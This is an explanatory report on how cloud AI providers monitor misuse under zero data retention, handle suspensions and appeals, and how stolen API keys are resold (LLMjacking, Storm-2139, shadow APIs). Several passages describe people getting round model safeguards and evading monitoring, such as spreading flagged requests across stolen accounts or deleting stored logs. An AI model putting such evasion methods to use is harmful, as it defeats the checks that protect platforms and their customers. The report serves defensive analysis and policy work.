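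In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR. On AWS, this covers only internal use, until December 31, 2026. An eligible bank can therefore use the models with ZDR for its analysts' assistant, but not for a public chatbot. The limit is sensible because members of the public are more likely than employees to misuse a chatbot.

The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for the rule, however. Anthropic said that criminals had stolen enterprise customers' credentials and that this was difficult to detect without monitoring, but the same announcement excused some enterprise customers from monitoring for several months. Real-time classifiers still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption after misuse. But during that period, a thief with an exempt bank's key would have faced the same request-by-request checks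 that Anthropic had called insufficient in June.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system also analyses prompts over time without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two ways to store the content. The customer can keep it on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

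If the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and choose to show OpenAI the conversation, for example to appeal a suspension.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. By November, its developer documentation listed the version with customer-controlled storage as an option for approved customers. OpenAI may also exclude a model from ordinary ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice. It may then keep that customer's prompts in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep and read content that its classifiers have flagged.

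OpenAI can tighten the terms for one suspicious customer, while Anthropic began with a rule for everyone who used a particular model and then made exceptions. OpenAI's approach is easier on honest customers, but somebody has to become suspicious first, which is difficult if the software has seen only one request at a time. Private Safety Processing is supposed to solve that problem, but OpenAI's August preview included no detection results for it.

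OpenAI describes these arrangements for its own API, which customers buy directly. Customers who use GPT through Azure, Bedrock or Google Cloud are subject to that platform's retention terms.

### When customers review themselves

Both systems rely on the customer being honest. If the customer is a front company for an extortion group, the criminals learn from an alert that they have been detected and can change their prompts until the alerts stop. Anthropic reduces this danger by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, which makes the initial check of the customer more important.

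It also matters what the developer or platform learns without the customer's help, and OpenAI has described the stronger design on this point. OpenAI receives at least a category and a severity, so it can suspend an account even if the customer says nothing. Anthropic says in its September announcement that flags go directly to the customer, and Abdullahi reports that the customer's team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary ZDR, but it does not explain in the announcement what it would learn from an EFS alert that a customer ignored.

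Even an honest company may be a poor judge of its own staff. If an analyst at a bank uses Claude to plan a fraud against the bank's clients, the security team has good reason to stop the analyst, but the bank may prefer to dismiss the analyst quietly rather than make a report that could reach its regulator. An outside reviewer would have less reason to conceal the misuse.

The company also needs people to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says "the alert queue is now yours to staff." A large bank already has a team that investigates security alerts day and night. A travel agency with twelve employees probably does not, and would be better off with AWS or Anthropic reading its flagged prompts.

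Self-review also makes it harder to learn from several customers' data together. If a criminal group uses credentials from five companies, each company's team sees only part of the activity. The monitoring software could in principle compare the five, but their data is stored in separate accounts under separate keys, and Anthropic has not said whether EFS does this. When Anthropic introduced retention in June, it said the data would help it recognise new attacks and reduce false alarms. Under EFS, it does not train its classifiers on the customer's data, so it depends on customers to tell it when a flag was wrong.

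Customers could also weaken the monitoring by deleting data too soon. The Stack reported that companies would hold the data under their own retention policies. If a company deleted everything after a day, the software could not connect Monday's request with Thursday's. Anthropic presumably requires a longer period, since the system would otherwise have little advantage over ZDR.

The case for self-review is much stronger when the threat is a stolen credential, because the customer is then a victim and usually wants to find the thief quickly. The customer also knows things that no outside reviewer does.

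Suppose a bank's internal assistant normally summarises loan applications during office hours. At three in the morning, requests for code to copy passwords from a hospital network start arriving under its key. A reviewer at AWS would see that the requests were suspicious, but might wonder whether the bank had hired penetration testers or started a new security project. The bank can check its test schedule, see whether the requests came from its own network and call the employee responsible for the key. It can then cancel that key while the rest of the bank keeps working. AWS, which knows less about the bank's systems, might have to suspend the whole account or wait for an answer to an email.

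Under ordinary ZDR, the classifiers might have blocked that first request, but a more careful thief could have spread the work over many harmless-looking requests. EFS gives the bank a chance to see the pattern. For this threat, an alert to the customer is probably more useful than an alert to Anthropic, provided someone reads it promptly.

The arrangement could fail if the thief has more than a key that can only send requests to Claude. The bank keeps the prompts in its own cloud account, and a thief with an administrator's credentials for it might be able to delete the logs, read a month of confidential prompts or redirect the alerts. Companies that use EFS should therefore store the prompts in a separate account from the one that uses the model, with different administrators.

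## From a flag to a suspended account

After a platform confirms a flag, it can ask the customer for an explanation, demand a fix, slow the account down, withdraw one model or the whole AI service, close the cloud account, or report the customer to the authorities. An honest customer can answer a question in an afternoon, but closing the account may also shut down the customer's website and databases, which often run on the same cloud.

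### What the platforms say they will do

According to the November 2026 copy of its Bedrock procedure, AWS may ask customers about their use of the service if its software finds a possible violation. It emails the question to the address on the AWS account. If the customer has broken the rules or does not reply, AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock. The address may belong to an engineer who left years ago, so a travel agency, for example, could lose its chat assistant because nobody there saw the email.

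AWS has broader powers under its general contract. According to ConductAtlas, the version dated August 14, 2026 lets AWS suspend a customer or any end user "immediately upon notice" for a material breach. It also lets AWS end the agreement if the customer does not correct a fixable problem within 30 days.

Microsoft contacts the customer later in the process. According to the July 2025 copy of its procedure, it first confirms the abuse and then emails the customer its conclusion. Customers "typically" get a chance to explain or fix the problem and to stop it from happening again, but Microsoft may suspend or terminate access without offering that chance if the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft does not say how many days a customer has to reply.

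As of November 2026, Google Cloud says its employees may ask a customer for clarification. A customer that does not deal with the problem, or whose abuse is severe or recurring, may lose access to the AI platform or to Google Cloud services altogether. In February 2026, Google described more steps for the Gemini API, which it offers directly to developers. After emailing the developer, Google may temporarily limit use, then temporarily suspend access. As a last resort, it may permanently close access to the API and to other Google services.

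Emailing customers with questions before reaching a conclusion, as AWS and Google describe, is fairer to honest customers. But it also alerts fraudsters that they should abandon the account, which is a good reason to skip this step in severe cases.

The only reports to outside authorities mentioned in these procedures are for apparent child sexual abuse material, which AWS may report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes such reports to police. Platforms can also go to court, as Microsoft did when it sued Storm-2139, a network that sold stolen access to its models.

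### Notice and appeals

Google publishes the most detail about suspensions. In the November 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, it describes four levels:

| What Google suspends | Main reasons | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| One project | A violation that the owner has not fixed | Everything running in that project |
| A billing account | Missed payments, suspected fraud or a violation | Everything that the billing account pays for |
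| A user's Google Cloud account | Repeated violations across projects | Access to their cloud projects, but not to Gmail |
| A user's whole Google account | A very serious violation or a legal requirement | Access to Google Cloud, Drive, Photos and other products |

A project keeps running after Google disables one owner's account as long as it has another active owner, so companies should name at least two.

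Google Cloud emails a warning with a deadline for fixing a violation, but may suspend a project without warning in a security emergency, according to the December 2024 copy of its *Policy violations FAQ*. The FAQ doesn't include the length of the deadline, which is given in the email. Google's contract for its Maps Platform, a separate product, allows 24 hours to correct a violation, according to ConductAtlas. If Google Cloud's deadline is similar, a small company warned on a Friday night could miss it.

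Since January 2025, Google has also sent some abuse notices to customers' system logs. Dininger and Sundararajan (2025), in *Introducing Google Cloud Abuse Event Logging to enable automated incident remediation*, explain that customers had found it difficult to respond consistently when notices came only by email. Software can monitor the log and alert whoever is on duty. However, the paper's examples are leaked keys, malware and cryptocurrency mining, so customers who break the AI rules may not get a log entry.

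To appeal, a customer fills in a form in the web console. According to the September 2026 copy of Google Cloud's instructions, the customer must explain what caused the problem, how it has responded, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether somebody had broken into the project. Google's FAQ says it answers most appeals within two business days. Khaled_m (2025), in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, reported waiting more than eight. In *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (ErikaB, 2026), a Google community manager acknowledged waits of up to three weeks and advised against appealing twice, because a duplicate can send the customer to the back of the queue.

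Google marks a suspended project for deletion only after nine months, so a customer is unlikely to lose its data during a slow appeal. But three weeks without a booking system in high season could ruin a small travel agency.

Neither AWS nor Microsoft describes a separate appeal in its AI procedures. Customers can argue their case when they answer the email, and AWS refers further questions to its account teams and support staff.

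### Mistaken suspensions

In the best-documented recent mistake, Google's automated systems suspended Railway's production account without warning on May 19, 2026. Railway runs applications for other developers and, according to The Stack, spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud. In *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write for Railway that the suspension was incorrect and that the same action affected many other accounts. The suspension has no reported connection with AI misuse.

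Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent ticket. The outage still lasted about eight hours because the disks, machines and network each had to recover separately. It also affected applications on AWS and on Railway's own machines, because Railway used a system on Google Cloud to direct traffic to them. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported that Railway had 3 million users and that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

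Google had made a similar mistake in 2018. eWeek reported at the time that the company apologised for cutting off a customer's critical application without warning and began reviewing its abuse-prevention processes.

Railway could reach its account manager within minutes, but small customers of Google's AI services describe a harder time. In *Project suspended for "Abuse Policy Violation" due to n8n testing loop*, a developer of an appointment-booking chatbot says Google suspended the project after a faulty test sent requests in a loop. A temporary usage limit would have contained the loop without suspending the project.

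In *Appeal* (2026), an independent developer describes accidentally publishing a Gemini key. Somebody used it to run up about $1,924 in charges overnight, and Google suspended the project. Suspension may well have been right here, because it stops a thief from spending more. But the victim then had to appeal and ask for a refund, and under Google's instructions, customers are financially responsible for charges that result from poor security. These are the customers' own accounts, and Google may have had reasons that they don't mention.

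In July 2025, AWS had a public dispute with software engineer Abdelkader Boudih. ITC.ua reported that AWS gave him five days, including a weekend, to verify his account and closed it 13 days after the request. In *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning*, Boudih blamed an internal mistake. AWS told Windows Central that it had warned him and that the account had failed a required check (*AWS Data Crisis*). He eventually recovered his data with one AWS employee's help, according to *AWS user's data returned* in Tom's Hardware. Even if AWS followed its rules, customers shouldn't have to find a sympathetic employee to recover their data.

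These cases are a reason to start with the narrowest sanction that would work. If a platform has withdrawn only a customer's access to a model and this turns out to be a mistake, it can restore that access without restarting any disks or networks.

### One account, many users

Even a justified suspension can cut off people who did nothing wrong, because one account may serve millions of end users. AWS's contract lets it suspend a single end user, but AWS cannot identify that user unless the application marks which user sent each request.

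Per-user identifiers can solve this. The application attaches the same code to every request from the same person. The platform sees only the code, but the customer can match it to a login. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes Microsoft's version, then in preview. The customer puts the code in a field called `user`, leaving out sensitive personal data. Microsoft's software scores each user with a weighted combination of results from classifiers and language models. It then reports the users whose scores pass a threshold, or a set number of the highest scorers, and the customer decides what to do about them.

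Suppose a chatbot has 200,000 users who send a million requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. The account gets about 1,000 false flags a day, so ten more from a scammer would be hard to notice amid the normal daily variation. But the average honest user sends five requests a day and gets a false flag about once in 200 days, so ten flags in one day under one user's code stand out. The customer can block that user's login without affecting anyone else.

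This works only if the customer is honest. A fraudster who owns the account can invent a new code for every request. A blocked user can also sign up again with another email address, and anonymous visitors to a chatbot may have no lasting identity to attach a code to.

Microsoft's reports on users were also separate from its abuse monitoring, in which it judged the customer's service as a whole. A customer that ignored the reports could therefore lose access because of what its users did.

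### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this. In May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that its first review found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations.

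On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Smith wrote that the investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said that Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content. He acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

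Business records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not what is in the files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that the investigation never examined the data. Microsoft still treated the evidence in its records as enough to disable the services.

Smith said that Microsoft does not read customers' content "in this type of investigation". In its abuse monitoring for AI models, however, authorized employees may read flagged prompts. The ministry also bought translation services from Microsoft, but reading its requests might not have helped, because a request to translate a phone call looks much the same whether or not the recording was lawful.

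Microsoft later published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft also noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. According to an excerpt from The Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the intended destination was AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

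Microsoft acted seven weeks after the Guardian's report, so the unit had plenty of time to copy its files. The suspension ended Microsoft's part in the alleged surveillance, but probably not the surveillance itself. Microsoft has since promised closer checks before it signs national-security contracts and has given employees a new way to report concerns anonymously. The reporting channel is especially relevant here because the decisive information came from people, not automated detection.

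### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and the cloud platforms cut off customers whom no one had accused of wrongdoing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States.

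Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and asked AWS to do the same. AWS told customers, in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that the withdrawal covered all users in all regions, but that other models, including Opus 4.8, still worked.

AWS promises customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a major function, unless it has to act sooner to comply with the law. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 that week had to switch to another model at once. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of users.

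Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, an attacker could have got that help from another model. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so it is hard to judge whether officials had a stronger reason.

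On June 26, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on July 1. Fable 5 was also working on Bedrock again that day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows a successful request at 15:50 Japan time, although requests through some other routes still failed.

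Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the incident still affected honest customers after they regained access to the model.

### What each sanction can stop

A usage limit is a mild sanction, but it can be effective against attacks that need many attempts. At 20 requests a day, trying 500 versions of a forbidden prompt would take 25 days. The limit would hardly affect the bank scammer, who can ask for 200 text messages in a few requests.

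The table gives rough judgements, based on what customers need in order to sign up.

| Sanction | What it can stop | How soon the customer could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Question or demand for a fix | Accidents and carelessness | No interruption |
| Usage limit | Attacks that need many requests | At once, but slowly |
| Loss of one model | Work that needs that model's particular abilities | Within minutes, with another model |
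| Loss of the AI service | Use of any hosted model through that account | Possibly the same day, with a new account or another cloud |
| Closure of the cloud account | Also any websites, machines and storage used for the misuse | Possibly the same day for models; longer to rebuild the rest |
| Loss of Anthropic's Red Team Access | Work that needs relaxed safeguards | Weeks at least, with a different organisation that can pass the checks |
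| Report to police | Further crimes, if police can reach the culprit | Depends on the police and courts |

The platform can make it harder for customers whose accounts it has closed to return by comparing new customers' sign-up details and the wording of their prompts with those of the closed accounts. AWS, Microsoft and Google do not explain in their suspension procedures whether they do this.

Suspension is therefore a much greater threat to a company that has given its real name and built its business on one cloud than to a fraudster with several payment cards. A criminal using someone else's account loses even less when the platform closes it, and needs only another stolen key to continue.

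## Stolen credentials and resold access

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to access AI models that someone else pays for. The usual credential is an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can send requests, and the platform cannot tell from the key alone whether the sender is its customer.

### What a thief gets with the key

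Suppose a developer at the travel agency accidentally publishes the agency's access key and the bank scammer finds it. The scammer can then use an account that has already passed the checks and may be exempt from human review. Months of ordinary questions about flights also make the account look harmless.

AWS adds the scammer's requests to the agency's bill, and any flags they raise count against the agency. If AWS asks about 200 text messages impersonating a bank, the agency can only deny requesting them, and a fraudster who owned the account would do the same. AWS can look for evidence of the theft, such as requests from an unfamiliar internet address, but it may suspend the account in the meantime, which would shut down the agency's assistant.

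The identity on file is also less useful to investigators because it leads them to the victim. They need connection records to get any further.

### Theft, testing, resale and use

Some thieves use stolen access themselves while others sell it, and several groups may share the work. Thieves get credentials from fake sign-in pages, malicious software, code that companies have published by accident, and break-ins at firms that store their customers' keys. They then test the keys with a few small requests. A reseller pools the working keys behind a single web address and charges subscribers for access.

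Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these resale services "transfer stations". It says many of their users are developers who want cheap access. Others live where the company that makes the model does not sell access, and some want to copy the model or commit crimes.

Pooling makes the reseller's customers harder to detect. In the earlier example of counting flags by account, 20 bad requests a day produced about ten flags, twice the threshold for an investigation. If a reseller spreads those requests over ten stolen accounts, each account gets about one flag, as many as an honest account in that example collects by mistake. Flags from several of the reseller's customers can still add up on one account, but the platform then sees unrelated requests under the name of a company that sent none of them.

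A wave of thefts in October 2026 shows how quickly the trade can work. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted nine companies that had disclosed security incidents that month, and added three more by November 3. Most of these companies run or build software for other developers. Public reports describe intruders searching for stored credentials, especially ones that give access to AI. One of the nine was Railway, whose account Google had suspended by mistake in May. Another, Zeabur, is closing because of its incident.

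Read and McCarthy, of the security firm Wiz, traced two stolen business keys to one of these break-ins. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. For the next few days, the keys were used for only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day, apparently to check that they still worked. Starting on the fourth day, one key was used to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock over 30 hours before it was shut off. Roughly 90% of those calls succeeded.

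The thief tried models from many developers, and all of them worked except Claude Fable. Read and McCarthy don't explain why, but the victim may not have agreed to the data retention that Bedrock requires for Fable 5.1. If so, a privacy setting also kept the thief from using the strongest model. About a tenth of the successful calls went to Claude Opus 4.8. AWS stores no prompts for that model, so it would have had no record of what those users wanted.

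### Storm-2139

Microsoft has sued one such network. In July 2024, it discovered that people were using its customers' Azure keys to produce images that its rules forbid. It later named the network Storm-2139.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the filing date as December 19, 2024. When the filings became public on January 10, Grande's *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* (2025) reported that a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

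On February 27, 2025, Microsoft identified four of the defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses them of controlling tools and stolen credentials that let others into the company's Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, "creators" wrote the tools and "providers" adapted and supplied them, often at several prices. "Users", who had detailed instructions for getting round the safeguards, generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

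According to the complaint, the network extended beyond Azure. One defendant had software for reaching models on Google's cloud, along with what looked like stolen Google keys, and the group copied images from Azure to a machine at AWS. Each cloud company could therefore have seen a different part of the operation.

Second, Microsoft found three more users who had gained access illegally but did not appear to have made anything its AI rules forbid. A classifier that screens prompts would have had nothing to flag, so only their use of the stolen key exposed them.

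Microsoft sued under laws against computer fraud, racketeering, trademark infringement and the circumvention of copyright protections, and brought two claims under Virginia law. It asked for damages and a court order to stop the conduct. It dropped its claims against a defendant in Illinois because they might complicate a criminal prosecution, but kept the right to bring them again. It also said it was preparing to refer members of the network to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

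Microsoft published its account in February 2025, before any final judgment, so it doesn't show whether any of the four defendants paid damages or faced charges. Even with a judgment, Microsoft would have difficulty collecting money from a defendant in Iran.

### The incidents Google and Mandiant investigated

By 2026, some victims were losing far more money. On November 2, Google published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a study by its Threat Intelligence Group and its incident-response business, Mandiant. The study draws on several break-ins that Mandiant handled that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

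Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and the total at some reached $1 million, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. These companies had losses serious enough to bring in specialist investigators, so the figures show how bad a theft can get but are little guide to typical losses. The October thefts left some individual developers with smaller bills, of hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to social media posts collected by Read and McCarthy.

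In the most expensive incident in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026), a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 a call. The thief was supplying Jet Night, a reseller that offers "unlimited" use of advanced models for about $60 a month. At that price, Jet Night would have to sell roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in what the victim owed.

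Google traced stolen keys to Jet Night. It also believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys, because a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The price is much weaker evidence than the traced keys, since a dishonest reseller could instead profit by serving a cheaper model under an expensive model's name or by signing up subscribers who hardly use the service.

Companies that don't use AI are also at risk. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never turned on the services the thieves used. The thieves switched on Bedrock or Google's Gemini API themselves, and the charges mounted within minutes or hours, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026). AWS made this easier in 2025 when it stopped requiring manual activation of Bedrock models. A company with no AI projects might not look at its AI charges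 until the monthly bill arrives.

### 35,000 sessions on decoy systems

Thieves also look for models that companies run themselves and have left open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how the security firm Pillar Security set up decoys that looked like such systems and recorded what attackers did. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys logged 35,000 attack sessions, or about 36 days of traffic at the reported average of 972 a day.

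Pillar linked part of this activity to silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below their normal prices. Automated scanners searched the internet for exposed systems, and the marketplace's infrastructure typically tested them two to eight hours later.

The number of sessions is a poor measure of theft from cloud customers. Nobody lost money, because the decoys belonged to Pillar. An exposed system that a company runs itself also differs from a Bedrock account, which rejects anyone without valid credentials. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign aimed at the connections between models and companies' internal files and databases. The study does show that attackers search systematically for exposed models and that somebody was selling the results.

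### Shadow APIs

Some buyers of unofficial access are university researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells indirect access to well-known models using its own credentials, does not disclose where it gets that access, and serves countries where the developer does not. The definition excludes Azure and other documented channels. It does not require theft, so a shadow API could run on accounts that its operator opened and paid for.

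Zhang and colleagues began with 2,113 papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 whose code was public. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for other projects that used the same web addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. In total, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Many of the papers' authors worked in places where model developers restrict access, such as China.

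The researchers compared three popular services with the official ones. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three. They also fingerprinted the models by sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed the check and another three deviated substantially from the official model.

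Such a mismatch is evidence that a service has substituted a cheaper model, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not proof. They found the services through academic code and tested only three, so the results may not hold for resellers that mainly serve criminals.

Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Eleven services used the free program OneAPI or software derived from it, such as NewAPI, which spreads requests over many keys and bills each user. Unit 42 has traced large numbers of calls made with stolen keys to websites that run the same kind of software, so a platform can't use the software alone to tell a thief from a reseller that pays its bills.

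### What would have limited the losses

Four kinds of defence recur in Unit 42's and Google's advice to customers, though each depends on how the thief got in.

Spending limits are the most direct safeguard. At $2,000 a minute, the thief who supplied Jet Night would have used up a $500 daily limit in 15 seconds. But the limit would stop the spending that quickly only if the platform added up charges as they occurred. If it added them up once an hour, the thief could spend about $120,000 before the limit took effect. A quota on requests or tokens avoids that delay, because the platform can count them as they arrive.

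According to Unit 42, many AI providers do not limit an account's use by default because they do not want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. A travel agency with a strict limit, for example, could lose its assistant on the first day of a summer sale. But a generous limit, perhaps five times the agency's use on its busiest day, would rarely affect honest use and would still prevent a million-dollar bill.

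Quotas can also be too loose to help. Bedrock rejected only about 6% of the calls in the October theft for exceeding quotas. The stolen key let AWS serve requests from regions around the world, and the thief used this to spread the load. A company whose application needs only one region and two models can restrict its key to those, which makes the key much less valuable to a reseller that advertises every leading model.

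Short-lived credentials expire, often after a few hours. In the October case, the heavy use began four days after the theft, so a credential that lasted 12 hours would have been useless by then. A short lifetime would have helped less in some of Unit 42's cases, in which stolen keys were in use at a transfer station within minutes. It also would not stop a thief who controls the system that issues new credentials.

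Alerts on unusual use can catch a theft before it becomes expensive. A few dozen extra calls a day are hard to notice in a busy account, and one group that Google studied tested its keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alarms. Alerts based on volume would miss this activity, but alerts for a new internet address might catch it, as might alerts for an application that has used a single model for months and suddenly calls a dozen. Honest developers also try new models, so the alert should go to someone who can ask them. In an account that has never used AI, the first request is reason enough to investigate, and Google advises companies to treat it as a critical security incident.

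Leaked-key scanning searches public code for credentials so that the owner or the platform can cancel them. It is well suited to catching keys that developers publish by accident. It would not have found the keys stolen in October, because the companies that lost them had stored them privately and the thieves had no reason to post them.

Unit 42 describes attackers who used stolen administrator accounts to create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts and logs. Sugue reports an incident in which the thief repeatedly created accounts inside the victim's cloud, soon deleted them, and watched the victim's bill to see how much the activity was costing. Cancelling one key would have achieved little. Companies should therefore send billing alerts to people outside the team that runs the cloud account, and require a login method that a fake sign-in page cannot capture.

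Customers have to set up most of these protections themselves, though Bedrock enforces request quotas by default and Google Cloud puts some leaked-key notices in the customer logs described earlier. But the small companies that most need a safe default are the least likely to have software that monitors those logs.

### Who pays

The account holder generally owes the charges at first, judging by the terms described earlier from Google on charges that result from poor security and from Anthropic on activity under a Bedrock account. Microsoft said the Storm-2139 keys were stolen from its customers, but did not mention in its announcement whether it refunded those customers.

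A platform can still cancel a charge as a favour, and a large customer with an account manager is probably better placed to ask. Unit 42 says that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that protect against this kind of theft, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Unit 42's description fits the contracts.

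David, a security engineer, advises companies to treat API keys like credit cards, though the keys have little of the same protection. US federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so card companies have to prevent fraud or absorb most of the losses. A company that loses an API key has no comparable limit on its liability.

There is a case for making customers pay for some of the stolen usage, since they decide where to keep their keys and would have less reason to be careful if theft cost them nothing. That argument is weaker for a company whose key was stolen in a break-in at a supplier, and weaker still for one that never used AI. The platform can also notice more easily than the customer can when an account that has never used a model starts spending $2,000 a minute. A fairer rule would make the customer pay up to a limit based on its normal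 use and make the platform cover the rest, unless the customer had chosen to remove the limit.

### After the lawsuits and takedowns

Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 led to a court order that took away a website the group needed. The first filing also helped Microsoft gather the information it used to identify people behind the aliases. A platform that only closes accounts or cancels keys learns much less about who was using them.

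Microsoft also calls the action a "powerful deterrent", citing the reaction on the group's channels. Members speculated about who the defendants were, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Some posted the lawyers' names and personal details online. This is good evidence that the suit frightened or angered people in the network, but it doesn't show how many of them stopped. Microsoft gives no figures for stolen use of Azure before and after the seizure.

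The wider trade continued. A year after the seizure, silver.inc was openly selling access to dozens of providers, and Cohen and Fogel noted that it was still running when they published. Sysdig, a cloud security company, concluded in early 2026 that LLMjacking had become a commercial business, though it relied partly on Pillar's research. By November, Jet Night was selling monthly subscriptions, and Google expected criminals to favour LLMjacking over stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

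One seizure did not remove the reasons to enter the resale business. Models became more expensive to use, developers continued to exclude some countries, and the software for running a resale service is free. Microsoft conceded that "no disruption is complete in one day." This does not show that the suit failed. Resale might have grown faster without it, and Storm-2139 mainly sold a way to make forbidden images, while the later services sell cheap access to everything.

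Four of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified have also closed. The researchers do not attribute the closures to legal action, and small services run by anonymous individuals may close for many reasons.

Cutting off the supply of keys has a more visible effect on resellers. Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, and Markovic reports that these probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. Subscribers who pay for unlimited access and keep losing it have a reason to leave. Victims can cancel keys without finding the operator or persuading a court in another country, but the reseller can resume as soon as it has new ones. Lawsuits make more sense against the people who run the larger services, particularly those in countries that will enforce a judgment or prosecute them.

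## Misuse the platform cannot see, or sees only in part

The bank scammer can also run a model on a rented machine, without a stolen key or a reseller. Many capable models are free to download, and prompts sent to one of these never reach a hosted model, so no platform's classifiers score those prompts.

### Downloaded models on rented machines

Suppose the scammer rents a virtual machine with one AI chip and copies a model with 8 billion weights onto it. The cloud platform knows the name and payment card on the account, the type of machine and the hours it ran. It can also see how much data the machine sent and received, and which internet addresses it communicated with. At two bytes per weight, the model would be a download of about 16 gigabytes from a site that distributes models, which is a good hint about the machine's purpose.

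The platform does not see the prompts or the answers. At 50 tokens a second, the machine would write 200 text messages of 50 tokens each in 200 seconds. The messages would total about 40 kilobytes, less than a small photograph, and would normally leave the machine encrypted. A travel agency testing a chatbot would leave much the same record. The platform is more likely to detect misuse if the machine attacks other computers or sends spam, because the platform can recognise that traffic without reading any prompts, and the victims may complain.

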